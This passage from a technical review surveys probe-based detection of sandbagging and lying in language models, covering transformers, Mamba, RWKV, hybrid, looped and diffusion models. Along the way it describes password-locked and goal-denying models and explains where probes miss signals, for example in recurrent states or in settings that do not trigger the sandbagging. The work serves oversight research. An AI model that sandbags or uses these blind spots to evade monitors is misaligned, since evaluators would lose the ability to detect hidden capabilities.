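They trained linear probes at six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and averaged the results. They also changed how the probe reads an answer. After the model acts, the evaluator appends a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fills in first "Yes" and then "No". If the answer was a lie, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is an admission. The score is

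probe output after the false reply − probe output after the true reply

If a conversation about fraud raises both outputs by the same amount, the difference stays the same. Using the difference should remove some false alarms caused by a conversation's topic or style, though nobody appears to have tried this on Baobab's double negatives.

In one experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues gave coding agents an ordinary task and secretly instructed some of them to carry out a second, harmful one. The best probe distinguished harmful steps from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Linear probes came within five percentage points of more complex probes on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 they scored 89%, while two probes that combined information across layers and tokens scored 98%.

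The agents in that experiment had read an instruction to misbehave. Other experiments tested lies that a reader could not identify from the transcript. In one, the researchers kept only exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to make it change its answer. In another, they asked models developed in China about 90 politically sensitive topics, and every probe reached at least 98% on all but the smallest model.

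They also tested eight models trained to deny a hidden goal. Their most complex probe, a small transformer, scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of them. A much simpler method compares the probabilities the model assigned to admitting and denying the lie. It did about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. Because this method uses only output probabilities, it is a useful baseline for an architecture whose activations are hard to interpret.

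The probe clearly failed on the model trained to fail English maths questions, scoring 63% on its denials. The score rose to 93% when the conversation contained an example of the model's sandbagging. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that without such an example, the model may not believe that it sandbags.

The same researchers found a similar pattern in a model they had trained to promote a fictional company only to business customers. The probe detected the model's denials almost perfectly in conversations with business customers, but with free users it caught only 2% of them, at a 2% false-alarm rate. A probe might therefore miss a sandbagging model if the evaluator questions it in a setting that does not trigger the sandbagging.

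### Detecting fine-tuning instead of sandbagging

A probe can perfectly separate a locked model from its original without detecting sandbagging, because training a lock also changes activations in ways unrelated to sandbagging, and the probe may learn those changes instead. Soopal and colleagues found that probes trained to distinguish a sandbagging model from its base model also flagged 99% of examples from harmless fine-tunes.

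For example, suppose the original model's average activation is (0, 0). Fine-tuning shifts it by (4, 0) as a side effect, and sandbagging adds (0, 1), so the locked model's average is (4, 1). The difference of means gives w = (4, 1). The original model then scores 0 and the locked model scores 17. A harmless fine-tune with the same side effect scores 16, far above a threshold of 8.5, halfway between the first two scores.

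Contrasting honest and dishonest prompts within a single model avoids this during training, because both sets of examples come from the same weights. The problem returns if the evaluator compares scores between models. Setting the threshold on the suspect model's own chats cancels a shift that affects all text equally, but it does not cancel a trained habit such as Baobab's, which appears mainly in answers to test questions. The best evidence on Cedar comes from comparing its scores with and without the password, because the weights are the same in both cases, but an evaluator testing a real suspect has no password to use.

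This confound could easily make a probe seem to work in a new architecture. An evaluator might lock a Mamba model, train a probe to distinguish it from the original Mamba and get an AUROC of 100%, even if the activations contained no usable trace of sandbagging. Architectures are also hard to compare, because the side effects depend on which weights the adapter changes. A benign control's adapter therefore has to change the same weights as the lock.

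### What the procedure assumes about the model

The standard procedure relies on four features of transformers that other architectures may lack.

- The model has a residual stream that carries the relevant information. Even in a transformer, a probe can miss a fact held in the key-value cache if the evaluator probes a layer before the one that reads it out. A recurrent state poses the same problem.
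- The model makes one forward pass per token, which gives one activation for each layer and token. A looped model produces several, and a diffusion model recomputes them at every denoising step. The evaluator then has to choose which ones to average, and use the same choice for training, testing and setting the threshold.
- Layers at the same relative depth do similar work. Taylor and colleagues probed layer 32 of 80 in Cedar and layer 132 of 332 in Yew, both about 40% of the way through. But 300 of Yew's layers do nothing, so its layer 132 could match almost any layer of the original model, depending on where the empty ones are.
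- Text runs from left to right, and later words cannot affect earlier activations. Leaving out the last five tokens of a training statement hides its ending only under this condition. In a diffusion model with bidirectional attention, the earlier tokens can already reflect the false ending, so the evaluator would have to remove it from the input. An appended follow-up question could likewise change the activations of the answer it asks about.

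## Probing state-space, RWKV and hybrid models

Because Mamba and RWKV have a residual stream, an evaluator can run the standard linear probe on them unchanged. However, Mamba 2.8B is a base model, trained only to continue text, and may not follow an instruction to be dishonest. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned it and RWKV-5 7B on chat data before trying to steer them. An evaluator who wants to train a probe on honest and dishonest prompts would probably need to fine-tune the models first too.

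State-space, RWKV and hybrid models store most of their information from earlier tokens in recurrent states, so it is harder than with transformers to know whether the residual stream is the right place to probe for sandbagging.

### Truth probes on Mamba and a matched transformer

The closest evidence comes from the "Bob" models, which learned to answer falsely when the prompt named Bob and truthfully when it named Alice. Paulo and colleagues trained probes to predict which answer was correct, not whether the model was lying. An evaluator could use these probes to find questions where the model gives one answer but the probe predicts that the other is correct.

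The probes were trained on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested on hard questions with Bob. Scoring covered only the questions where the true label differs from Bob's. An AUROC of 100% therefore means the probe's scores fully agree with the true labels, and 0% means they fully agree with Bob's false labels.

The paper describes seven methods and reports scores for six. Linear discriminant analysis resembles difference of means but corrects for correlations between activations. CCS and CRC use contrast pairs, which present the same question with each possible answer, and need no labels. CCS looks for a direction that gives opposite answers opposite scores, and CRC takes the direction along which the pairs differ most. The table shows average AUROCs over eleven tasks.

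| Probe | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM-3B (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76% | 69% |
| Difference of means | 78% | 75% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 72% | 66% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 76% | 71% |
| CCS, trained on Alice prompts | 71% | 70% |
| CRC, trained on Alice prompts | 71% | 68% |
| CCS, trained on all prompts | 54% | 54% |
| CRC, trained on all prompts | 69% | 66% |

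The paper's summary gives 52% for BTLM on contrast pairs, but its task-by-task results average 71%. Mamba scores at least as high as the transformer throughout, though the comparison covers only one model of each kind. Training CCS and CRC on all prompts is closest to a real audit, in which the evaluator does not know when the model is being honest, and CCS trained this way was barely better than guessing.

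The results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On questions about authors, addition and subtraction, Mamba's own answers scored 81% to 91% with Alice and 21% to 31% with Bob, so it had clearly switched to the false labels. Difference of means still scored 82%, 73% and 68% on the same questions with Bob. On capital cities, Mamba's answers scored 91% with either name, which suggests that the training never made it lie about them, so the probes' good results there are only weak evidence that they work when the model lies. This reading holds only if the model's answers were scored against the true labels, as the probes were.

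The probes also missed knowledge that the model had. On squaring, Mamba scored 77% with Alice, but no probe scored above 52% on the Bob questions.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies a risk in training a probe only on truthful answers. In those examples, the correct answer is always the answer the model gives, so the probe may learn to predict the model's output instead of the truth, and then score near 0% when the model lies. The paper found this at the final layer, where probes trained on both truthful and deceptive contexts scored 100%. Paulo and colleagues read each probe at the earliest layer where it became informative, which may have helped them avoid the problem.

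### An anomaly detector that may detect the wrong thing

Paulo and colleagues also tested a detector that needs no examples of lying. For each question, they collected the probe's scores from all layers into one list. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the lists from easy Alice questions and measured how far each new list fell from it. The detector distinguished hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions with AUROCs of 76% to 82% on Mamba, depending on the probe, and 81% to 85% on BTLM.

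These figures probably overstate how well the detector identifies lying. On modular arithmetic, the version built from logistic-regression probes separated the two contexts with an AUROC of 97%, but the probe scored 46% at identifying the truth, and Mamba's answers scored 59% with either name. The detector may have been responding only to the name Bob in the prompt. An evaluator can check for this by training the model on a third name that leaves its answers unchanged. If the detector flags that name too, it is detecting unusual prompts.

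### What the residual stream can miss

A Mamba layer adds to the residual stream r only what it reads out of its state h_t at the current token:

r_next = r + W_out [g_t × (C_t h_t + D x_t)]

Here W_out is the output projection, and g_t is a gate that the layer computes from the current token and applies by entrywise multiplication. In Mamba 2.8B, each channel stores 16 numbers, and C_t combines them into one. Suppose a channel stored only two numbers, (5, 0), where the 5 records a password. If C_t is (0, 1), the layer reads out 0, and a probe on the residual stream can't detect the password. The layer would still read out 5 at a later token where C_t is (1, 0).

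Some linear-attention layers also discard the overall size of what they read from their state. The layer in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) normalizes this readout before gating it and returning it to the residual stream.

Each layer computes what it writes to its state from the residual stream, so a probe on that stream could detect a password while the model is reading it. The probe could still miss a sum that the state accumulates over many tokens. For example, a model might start sandbagging once it has seen about ten exam questions. Each question would add a little to the state, but no single token's residual vector would contain the total until some layer read it out.

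Mamba's state is a weighted sum over tokens, so it can hold information that a probe on individual tokens misses. In a transformer, each cached key and value comes from one token's residual vector, so a probe that checks every token and layer has access to the same information as the cache. Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens partly compensates for this problem in Mamba, but it gives every token equal weight, while Mamba's weights depend on the text.

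Anything that changes the answer must reach the residual stream by the time the model produces the affected token. But it may arrive late and appear only as a shift toward the wrong answer, which would look like an ordinary mistake.

### Reading hidden concepts from the state

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, compared the residual stream with the recurrent states by fitting a separate Jacobian lens to each. A Jacobian lens translates activations into words without labelled examples. It estimates how small changes to an activation would, on average, alter the model's final residual vector, then applies the model's own output layer.

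They then looked for concepts that the model needed but that were not its expected output. A score of 1 means the lens always ranks the concept first among all words in the vocabulary, and 0 means it never ranks the concept in the top 100. The table shows results for Mamba-2 2.7B.

| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
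| Multilingual questions | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Order of operations | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Typo correction | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Word association | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Poetry | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Shuffling the state's entries before applying the lens lowered the scores to between 0.02 and 0.16, so the state's larger size does not explain the advantage. The state also scored higher than the residual stream on five of the six tasks in the original Mamba, five in one version of Mamba-3, and four in another.

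Wang and Reid showed the gap that the equation predicts by asking Mamba-2 what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. At one layer, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. A probe that read only the residual stream in the middle of the question would have missed "Seattle".

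The residual stream is sometimes a better place to look than the state. When the prompt asked about the emerald as a birthstone, "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never reached the state lens's top 100. These examples involved ordinary facts, and nobody appears to have published a deception or sandbagging probe trained on a recurrent state. Barez and colleagues still list how such states store information as an open question.

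### Steering through the state

A concept that a probe can read may have no effect on what the model does, so steering experiments help by testing for an effect. Paulo and colleagues averaged the activations for answers that showed a behaviour, subtracted the average for answers that did not, and added the difference back while the model answered new questions. Adding it to the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in BTLM. Steering worked best in the middle layers and had little or no effect on some behaviours, including flattery and refusal.

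They could also steer Mamba and RWKV-5 by changing the recurrent state. Changing both the state and the residual stream usually worked slightly better than changing either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. They suggest this is because steering the residual stream already alters the state, since later writes to the state depend on the residual stream.

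Wang and Reid got more varied results when they inserted a word into a model's state and asked the model to name it. To help the model, they began its reply with an acknowledgment that something had been inserted. Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid, named the word in 93 of 99 trials, and Mamba-3 did so in 49 of 101. Mamba-2 named it in 4 of 99, and the original Mamba never did. When they inserted the word into the residual stream instead, Nemotron never named it. A state can therefore control what a model writes, but the original Mamba may need a different kind of edit.

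### Choosing a reading site

An evaluator can read the residual stream, the output of a single layer, or the recurrent state. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) gives the size of the state in one layer as the expansion factor times the residual width times the number of entries per channel. For Mamba 2.8B, this is

2 × 2,560 × 16 = 81,920

| Site in Mamba 2.8B | Numbers per token in each layer | Main advantage | Main drawback |
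|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 2,560 | The standard procedure works unchanged | Stored information may be absent at that token |
| Layer output before the final projection | 5,120 | Isolates what one layer has just read from its state | Still shows only what the layer reads out |
| Recurrent state | 81,920 | Contains stored information and running totals | Needs far more training examples |

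The three values needed for this calculation are in the model's configuration file. Mamba-2 normally stores 128 entries per channel, which would give 655,360 entries per layer at the same width. In linear attention, each head stores a square matrix, as *HydraHead* (2026) describes. A head with a width of 128 therefore has 16,384 state entries, and a layer has many heads.

With a few hundred examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly at all three sites, including random ones. Its accuracy on the training data therefore means nothing. The larger site also does worse on new data. Suppose a difference-of-means probe has n examples of each class and d inputs, each with independent noise of size 1, and the true class averages are a distance δ apart. The probe separates new examples by about

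δ² / √(δ² + 2d/n)

standard deviations. With δ = 3 and n = 200, the separation is 1.53 for the residual stream and 0.31 for the state. The AUROCs are about 86% and 59%, compared with 98% for a probe that knew the true direction. To match the residual-stream probe, the state probe would need 6,400 examples per class instead of 200. The state may of course contain a stronger signal, which would reduce that number.

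Storage is another constraint. Saving the states of all 64 layers in 32-bit precision takes about 21 megabytes per token, or 10 gigabytes for a 500-token answer. The residual stream needs about a thirtieth of that. An evaluator can instead save the state once, at the end of the prompt, because that state already summarizes the earlier text.

### Making the state smaller

Principal component analysis can reduce the state to the few hundred directions that vary most between examples, but those directions may miss a faint trace of sandbagging. A Jacobian lens can map the state to 2,560 numbers without labels. It keeps directions that tend to affect the model's output, so it is a better first choice if the evaluator has the resources to fit one.

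Simply averaging the state is riskier. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) averaged the 16 entries in each channel of Mamba 130M's final state and trained a small neural classifier on the result. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the classifier labeled all 1,043 sentences grammatical, including the 322 that were not. Classifiers trained on the layer's outputs did not collapse to a single label.

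Wagh and Singh argue that the state is nearly the same for every sentence, but their averaged state let a classifier identify positive and negative film reviews with 79% accuracy, so it cannot have been constant. Their argument rests on an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between these averaged states, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Vectors this similar can still carry information. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998 but point in opposite directions once their average is subtracted. Wagh and Singh normalized each vector separately and did not subtract the average over all examples. An evaluator should rescale each entry across the training examples before concluding that the state carries no useful information.

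### A detector that reads layer outputs

Le Mercier and colleagues built CLASP, a successful classifier that uses Mamba's layer outputs to flag text that corrupts the model's memory. They took 5,120 numbers from each of 64 layers. This matches Mamba 2.8B's inner width, so they seem to have read the outputs before the final projection. They reduced these numbers to 409 features per token, made up of 45 individual activations and summary statistics from 26 layers, and trained a decision-tree classifier on them.

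CLASP's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 95.9% on single tokens and 99.3% on whole documents. On kinds of harmful text unlike its training examples, the averages fell to 79.2% and 91.6%. Le Mercier and colleagues put harmless sentences of similar form in the same positions in other documents to keep the classifier from learning where the insertions were. Someone testing for a password could use the same control.

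Memory corruption is probably easier to detect than sandbagging, because it causes a sharp spike in the layer outputs at the harmful token, while a password might change only a few entries in the state. Still, CLASP shows that an event in Mamba's memory can leave a usable trace outside the state.

### Probe evidence from hybrid models

Most probe results on hybrids come from studies that were not about architecture. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models with hidden goals, all versions of the hybrid Qwen 3.6 27B. Linear probes on the residual stream had a median AUROC of 90% on the models' denials, compared with 91% for the most complex probe. A linear probe can therefore find a clear signal of lying in a hybrid's residual stream.

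The version trained to fail English maths questions was the exception. All four types of probe scored between 60% and 64% on its denials, so more complex probes did not help. Comparing the probabilities of admitting and denying the behaviour scored 72%. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, scored 80%, but even the oracle caught only 6% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

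None of these detectors read the recurrent states, so the missing signal could have been in those states. Hollinsworth and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was sandbagging. They also suggest that the model's wording may have confused the probe, because its reasoning said that it was trained to underperform, not that it does underperform.

The probes also read only six of the model's 64 layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of its depth (layers 19, 27, 35, 43, 51 and 58 after rounding). If the pattern of three gated-delta layers and one attention layer repeats every four layers, the first five of these layers all fall at the same point in the pattern. Probes might do better or worse at the other three points.

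*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrids with either gated-delta or Mamba-2 layers, these linear-attention layers help determine what the model looks up, while the attention layers do the lookup. In a password-locked hybrid, information about the password might therefore appear in the residual stream only after an attention layer has retrieved it, so an evaluator should read the stream immediately before and after several attention layers.

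Wang and Reid also tested the hybrid Nemotron 3.5. Reading its recurrent state as well as the residual stream improved the recovery of hidden concepts on four of six tasks, even though they did not read the attention cache. Qwen 3.6 27B is also a hybrid, although they list it as a transformer, and its figures cover only the residual stream. Pythia 2.8B is their only transformer. After an 80-word list, their lens could recover about 2 earlier words from Pythia's residual stream, 3 from Nemotron's states and 6 to 8 from the states of pure Mamba models.

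The most useful missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Cooney and colleagues released models that sandbag on maths questions only in English. Their written reasoning mentioned sandbagging 94% of the time on new maths questions. An evaluator could give one of these models the same questions in English and French, remove the written reasoning, and compare the probe's scores on the answers. Running the original Qwen model on both sets would show how much of the difference comes from the language.

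No published deception probes appear to exist for Jamba, Kimi Linear or Qwen3-Next, an earlier Qwen hybrid. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes another candidate, Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model in which gated-delta layers replace most of the attention layers. An evaluator could lock Olmo Hybrid and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 transformer in the same way and compare the probes, though differences in the models' training would complicate the comparison.

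### Signs of failure and what to do

Some probes fail because of the layer chosen. Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input words and to predict output words, and Paulo and colleagues found that its earliest layers mostly encode the current input word. Wang and Reid found that concepts often became readable in the state at earlier layers than in the residual stream. The evaluator should therefore choose the best layer separately for each site, using examples that are not in the final test.

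Differences in scale between coordinates cause other problems for probes. In Mamba-2, one of the 2,560 residual coordinates is typically 128 times as large as the median coordinate, and on average it accounts for 85% of the residual stream's squared length. Mamba-3 has a similar coordinate, but the original Mamba and Nemotron 3.5 are much less dominated by a single coordinate. A probe trained on unscaled activations could depend almost entirely on the dominant coordinate. Deleting it from the model doesn't solve the problem, because Wang and Reid found that Mamba-2 then failed every question it had previously answered correctly.

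| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The probe gives every example the same label | A large shared average hides small differences | Subtract the average and rescale each entry across examples |
| One coordinate determines most of the score | That coordinate is far larger than the rest | Rescale it in the probe's input, but leave the model unchanged |
| The probe also fits shuffled labels but fails on new examples | Too many inputs for the number of examples | Collect more examples, compress the state or read a smaller site |
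| AUROC falls far below 50% when the model lies | The probe learned the model's output instead of the truth | Train on truthful and false contexts, and try earlier layers |
| Detection weakens as text separates the password from the question | The trace fades from the state, or no layer is reading it out | Check that the lock still works at that distance, then probe the state |
| A state probe works at one token and fails at the next | The state's coordinates change with position, as in Mamba-3 | Convert the states to a common set of coordinates first |
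| A hybrid's probe works only after attention layers | The attention cache may be carrying the password | Test the recurrent states separately before crediting them |

A probe's threshold can also become unreliable as the password's trace in the state fades. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that a token's influence on Mamba's state decays exponentially with distance. If the trace loses 1% of its strength per token, it is about 1.65 times as strong after 50 tokens as after 100. A probe with a threshold set at 50 tokens could therefore miss the password at 100, even if it has found the right direction. Training examples and ordinary chats should cover the same range of lengths as the capability test.

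## Probing looped and diffusion language models

To probe an ordinary transformer, an evaluator chooses a layer and a set of tokens. Looped and diffusion models add a third choice, the loop or denoising step, and a probe direction that works at one step may fail at another. The threshold can fail even if the direction still works. Suppose a probe has no constant term and a threshold of 1, and at loop 4 honest answers score 0.6 and deceptive ones score 2. If the model's states double in length by loop 8 without changing direction, the honest answers score 1.2 and the evaluator wrongly flags all of them as deceptive.

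The studies below measured how well simple methods could extract information from a model's activations, such as the answer to a sum, the sentiment of a review or whether a program works. None of them tested a sandbagging model or a deception probe.

### What can be decoded inside Huginn's loop

Huginn-3.5B has two layers before its loop, four inside it and two after it (the coda). In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the model short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and had it answer without writing out its working. They ran the loop 16 times and decoded every layer's output in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to an intermediate state and lists the highest-scoring words. The coda lens passes the state through the coda first.

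The two methods gave opposite results. Across 100 questions, the logit lens often found numbers in the outputs of the first three loop layers but almost none in the fourth. With the coda lens, nearly all the top words from the fourth layer were numbers, and almost none from the first two layers were. From the same fourth-layer state, the logit lens produced "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced "6", "5" and "1". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output has to serve as input to both the next loop and the coda.

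A deception probe trained on the third layer may therefore fail on the fourth, so each layer in the loop needs its own probe. But the results don't show that a linear probe trained on the fourth layer would fail, because a probe learns its own directions from labelled examples, while the logit lens uses fixed directions from the output layer. The coda lens may also overstate what one state contains, because the coda's attention layers can bring in information from other tokens.

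Lu and colleagues also looked for signs that Huginn solves these sums in stages by tracking the intermediate result and the final answer on 67 questions it answered correctly. Both became readable within the first few loops, and the intermediate result did not clearly come first. Evaluators therefore can't count on finding a loop where the right answer has appeared but the decision to withhold it has not.

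Huginn starts its loop from random numbers, so two runs on the same question can differ, especially in early loops. The evaluator should either fix the random seed or include several starts in the training data. Huginn is also weak without written working. It got 19% of the short sums right, and on grade-school maths it scored only 4.9% at 32 loops, compared with 24.9% when it could write out its reasoning, so a locked Huginn would need to write out its working to have much skill to hide.

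### Where the loop settles

In some looped models, each layer's state stops changing from one loop to the next after enough loops. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models on 256 grade-school maths questions in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* and measured how far each layer's state was from its value at loop 128. The distance shrank quickly in Huginn, Parcae 770M and a version of Llama converted into a looped model. Each layer in these three models settled at its own fixed state, so later loops repeated the same cycle. In Ouro 1.4B, the layers' states kept drifting.

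In the three models that settle, a probe trained on one layer at loop 20 should also work on that layer at loop 30, because the activations are nearly the same. It might not work at loop 2 or on the next layer. This reason to expect a probe to carry over doesn't apply to Ouro. Ouro's attention patterns also drifted when it ran for more loops than in training, so evaluators should train and use its probes at its normal four loops. Evaluators who also add noise to a model's weights should retrain their probes on the noisy model, because errors in the weights can change the state the model settles into.

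Blayney and colleagues also trained linear probes at every layer and loop to pick the right answer to multiple-choice science questions. In Huginn, probe accuracy rose steeply for about ten loops and then levelled off. A probe that reads only the first few loops could therefore miss information that appears later.

The length of the states can keep growing even when their direction hardly changes. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, trained looped models with 44 million and 129 million parameters to predict the next word after each of four loops. The output layer rescaled every state to a standard size before predicting, so a state's length had no direct effect on the prediction and training did little to limit it. By the fourth loop, the average length in the larger model was about 56,000, compared with 77 when the output layer did not rescale the states.

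Resetting each state to the length it had after the first loop barely changed the predictions. The extra length therefore had little effect on the model's output, but it could dominate a probe trained on unscaled states. Some tokens' vectors in these models also had lengths above 100,000, so an average over tokens would mostly reflect those few. The evaluator should scale every token's vector to the same length before averaging. This problem may be smaller in Huginn, which normalizes its states inside the loop.

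### When the answer appears

The best loop to read can depend on how hard the question is. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a 30-million-parameter looped model on made-up facts and asked questions that required chaining one to ten of them. The right answer typically first ranked first after one loop for single-fact questions and after four loops for ten-fact questions. When it did, the gap between the top two answers typically jumped by about 6 to 8 logits in one loop. The intermediate facts never became readable through the output layer.

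A deception probe that always reads loop 2 would read the model's state after the answer had appeared on easy questions, but before it had appeared on hard ones. If the deceptive training examples were harder than the honest ones, the probe could learn to detect difficulty instead of deception. The evaluator can avoid this by matching the two sets for difficulty, or by counting loops from the one where the model's final answer first ranks at the top.

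### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Coconut, one of the looped models Li tested, and the similar CODI feed their output back in place of the next word, so their hidden reasoning takes up a few extra token positions, called latent tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained small versions of both with six latent tokens. They decoded each one into its ten most likely words and searched these for the numbers in a complete correct solution.

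On grade-school maths, they found such a solution for 65% to 93% of the correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and less often for problems answered incorrectly. The search accepted any of several valid solutions, which makes chance matches more likely, but the intermediate steps were still far easier to read than in Huginn. A wrong answer alongside a complete correct solution would be a good reason to examine a suspect model more closely.

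The latent tokens don't always affect the answer. On two logic tests, the models almost always gave the same answer without them. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied similar models with up to 8 billion parameters. A linear map could largely recover the model's representation of written reasoning steps from its latent vectors, yet removing every latent vector changed only 10.7% of answers. Small edits that pushed a vector towards the correct answer changed up to 24.1% of answers, so the vectors can influence the result, even though most answers didn't depend on them.

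An evaluator should therefore first remove the latent tokens and check whether the suspect model's answers change. If they don't, a signal of sandbagging is more likely to be in the prompt tokens or the answer.

### Sentiment in diffusion models

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, trained linear probes at many layers of LLaDA and Dream to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They hid half the words in each of 2,000 reviews, repeated this three times with different words hidden, and averaged the activations over tokens.

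| Layer | Dream (28 layers) | LLaDA (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 86.4% |
| 8 | 95.0% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| 23 | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| Last | 98.0% | 97.9% |

These scores are surprisingly high for reviews with half their words missing. Zhou and colleagues balanced positive and negative reviews in their cross-validation, but they don't mention keeping all three copies of a review in the same fold. If copies of the same review were in both the training and test data, the probe could have matched some reviews to their copies instead of detecting sentiment.

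The table also covers only one level of masking, so it doesn't show whether a probe trained on half-masked text works near the start or end of generation. Zhou and colleagues give some evidence from MDLM, a smaller diffusion model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Most of the features they checked distinguished sentiment or topic about equally well at all levels of masking. Others changed a lot, including one that was almost useless on nearly complete text but much more informative on almost fully masked text. A pooled probe might work by relying on the stable features.

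Different properties also form at different times. In MDLM, topic features reached half of their total rise after 2% of the denoising steps, while sentiment took 23%. In Dream, all the properties formed in the last quarter of the steps. Nobody knows when a sign of sandbagging would appear, so the evaluator needs to record every step.

Zhou and colleagues also steered sentiment, topic and style, and measured the results with separate classifiers. Steering with probe directions raised the classifiers' average confidence in the target property from 31% to 90% for Dream, but only from 35% to 45% for LLaDA. Steering LLaDA with sparse-autoencoder features raised it to 95%, but made the text much less fluent.

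The timing of the steering also mattered. In MDLM, steering at every step raised average confidence from 34% to 90% but also raised perplexity from 46 to 86. Concentrating the steering on the steps where each property was forming raised confidence to 89% and perplexity to only 60. An evaluator who tries to steer a suspect diffusion model out of sandbagging should therefore test different groups of steps, because steering at every step might damage the skill the evaluator is trying to reveal.

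### The denoising step as a confounder

Diffusion models also represent how much of the answer they have generated. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on single tokens from LLaDA and Dream to predict what fraction of the answer the model had filled in. Probes built from small neural networks explained more than half of the variance at every layer of LLaDA. Linear probes worked well in the early and middle layers of both models, but in the final layers they did no better than always guessing the average.

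A linear deception probe that fails in the last layers could be missing information that a nonlinear probe would find. If the deceptive training examples came from later denoising steps than the honest ones, a probe might also appear to succeed by detecting late steps instead of deception. Subtracting the average activation for each layer and step removes much of this problem.

Rulli and colleagues used the same averages for steering. They replaced the average μ for the current step with the average for a target step:

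h′ = h − μ_current + μ_target

Steering a late layer towards the end of the denoising process made the model more confident, and steering it towards the start made it less confident. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect. Steering towards the final step lowered LLaDA's grade-school maths score only from 84.3% to 81.0%, but lowered Dream's from 68.8% to 23.1%, largely because Dream ended its answers too soon. Changes at layer 6 of LLaDA had mostly faded by the last layers, so a failed steering attempt at an early layer is weak evidence that a direction has no effect.

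### Reading whether an answer is correct

A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer may contain a sign that the answer is wrong, or information about the right one. A probe for correctness could therefore help detect sandbagging without examples of deception.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of probe on six diffusion models that write code. Each model attempted programming problems several times, and the paper keeps only the problems with both passing and failing attempts. It uses a difference-of-means probe and compares only attempts at the same problem, so the probe can't succeed just by recognizing easy problems.

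At the best layer, AUROCs ranged from about 68% to 82%. The probe also worked when passing and failing programs differed by a tiny edit, such as replacing "<" with "<=". On two sets of these edited programs, it scored 67% and 69% for DiffuCoder-7B, which suggests that it detected more than coding style.

On 19 problems, the probe scored 84.2% for DiffuCoder, which is not clearly better than the 83.8% from the best measure of the model's own confidence. This confidence baseline is worth including in an evaluation because it needs only the output probabilities. The DiffuCoder probe read the last denoising step, after the program was complete. To test whether a model internally represents a mistake while writing it, an evaluator would have to probe earlier steps.

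Steering with the probe direction did not improve DiffuCoder's code. The model solved 15 of 30 tasks without steering, 14 when Miglani and colleagues steered it towards passing and 5 when they steered it towards failing. Steering it in random directions left it at 14 or 15. A single direction for "correct" may not contain the information needed to fix a particular bug.

This failure could be useful in a sandbagging test. A general push towards correctness can't give an honest model a skill it lacks, but a sandbagging model already has the skill. If the push raised a suspected model's score and left a benign control's score unchanged, that would be much better evidence of sandbagging than the probe's reading alone. Tan and colleagues used a similar edit to restore most of the lost ability in their locked transformers, though they used a direction for sandbagging, not correctness.

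### Why a correctness signal does not show intent

Models that are not sandbagging can also contain signs that their answers are wrong. The code models had no known reason to sandbag, but the probe could often identify their failures. A model may detect a likely bug without being able to fix it.

Honest models can also contain traces of answers they cannot give. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) studied a small looped model that was not sandbagging, and trained linear probes to predict the right answers to questions it was not yet answering correctly. The probes found only weak traces. On questions in symbols, the probe was right 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for an untrained model. On English-like questions, it was right 5.6% of the time, barely above the 4.8% expected from how common each answer was.

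A right answer that appears and then disappears may be a sign of sandbagging, but it can have other causes. Ouro performs worse when run for more loops than it was trained on, so a looped model that isn't sandbagging can also move from a right answer to a wrong one.

Suppose that when a model answers incorrectly, a probe finds the right answer inside it 80% of the time if the model is sandbagging and 40% of the time if it is honest. One such finding would raise an initial 20% probability of sandbagging to only 33%. Further findings on similar questions would add less than the first, because they are not independent. The evaluator therefore needs to measure how often the probe finds the right answer behind honest mistakes, using a benign control and questions of similar difficulty.

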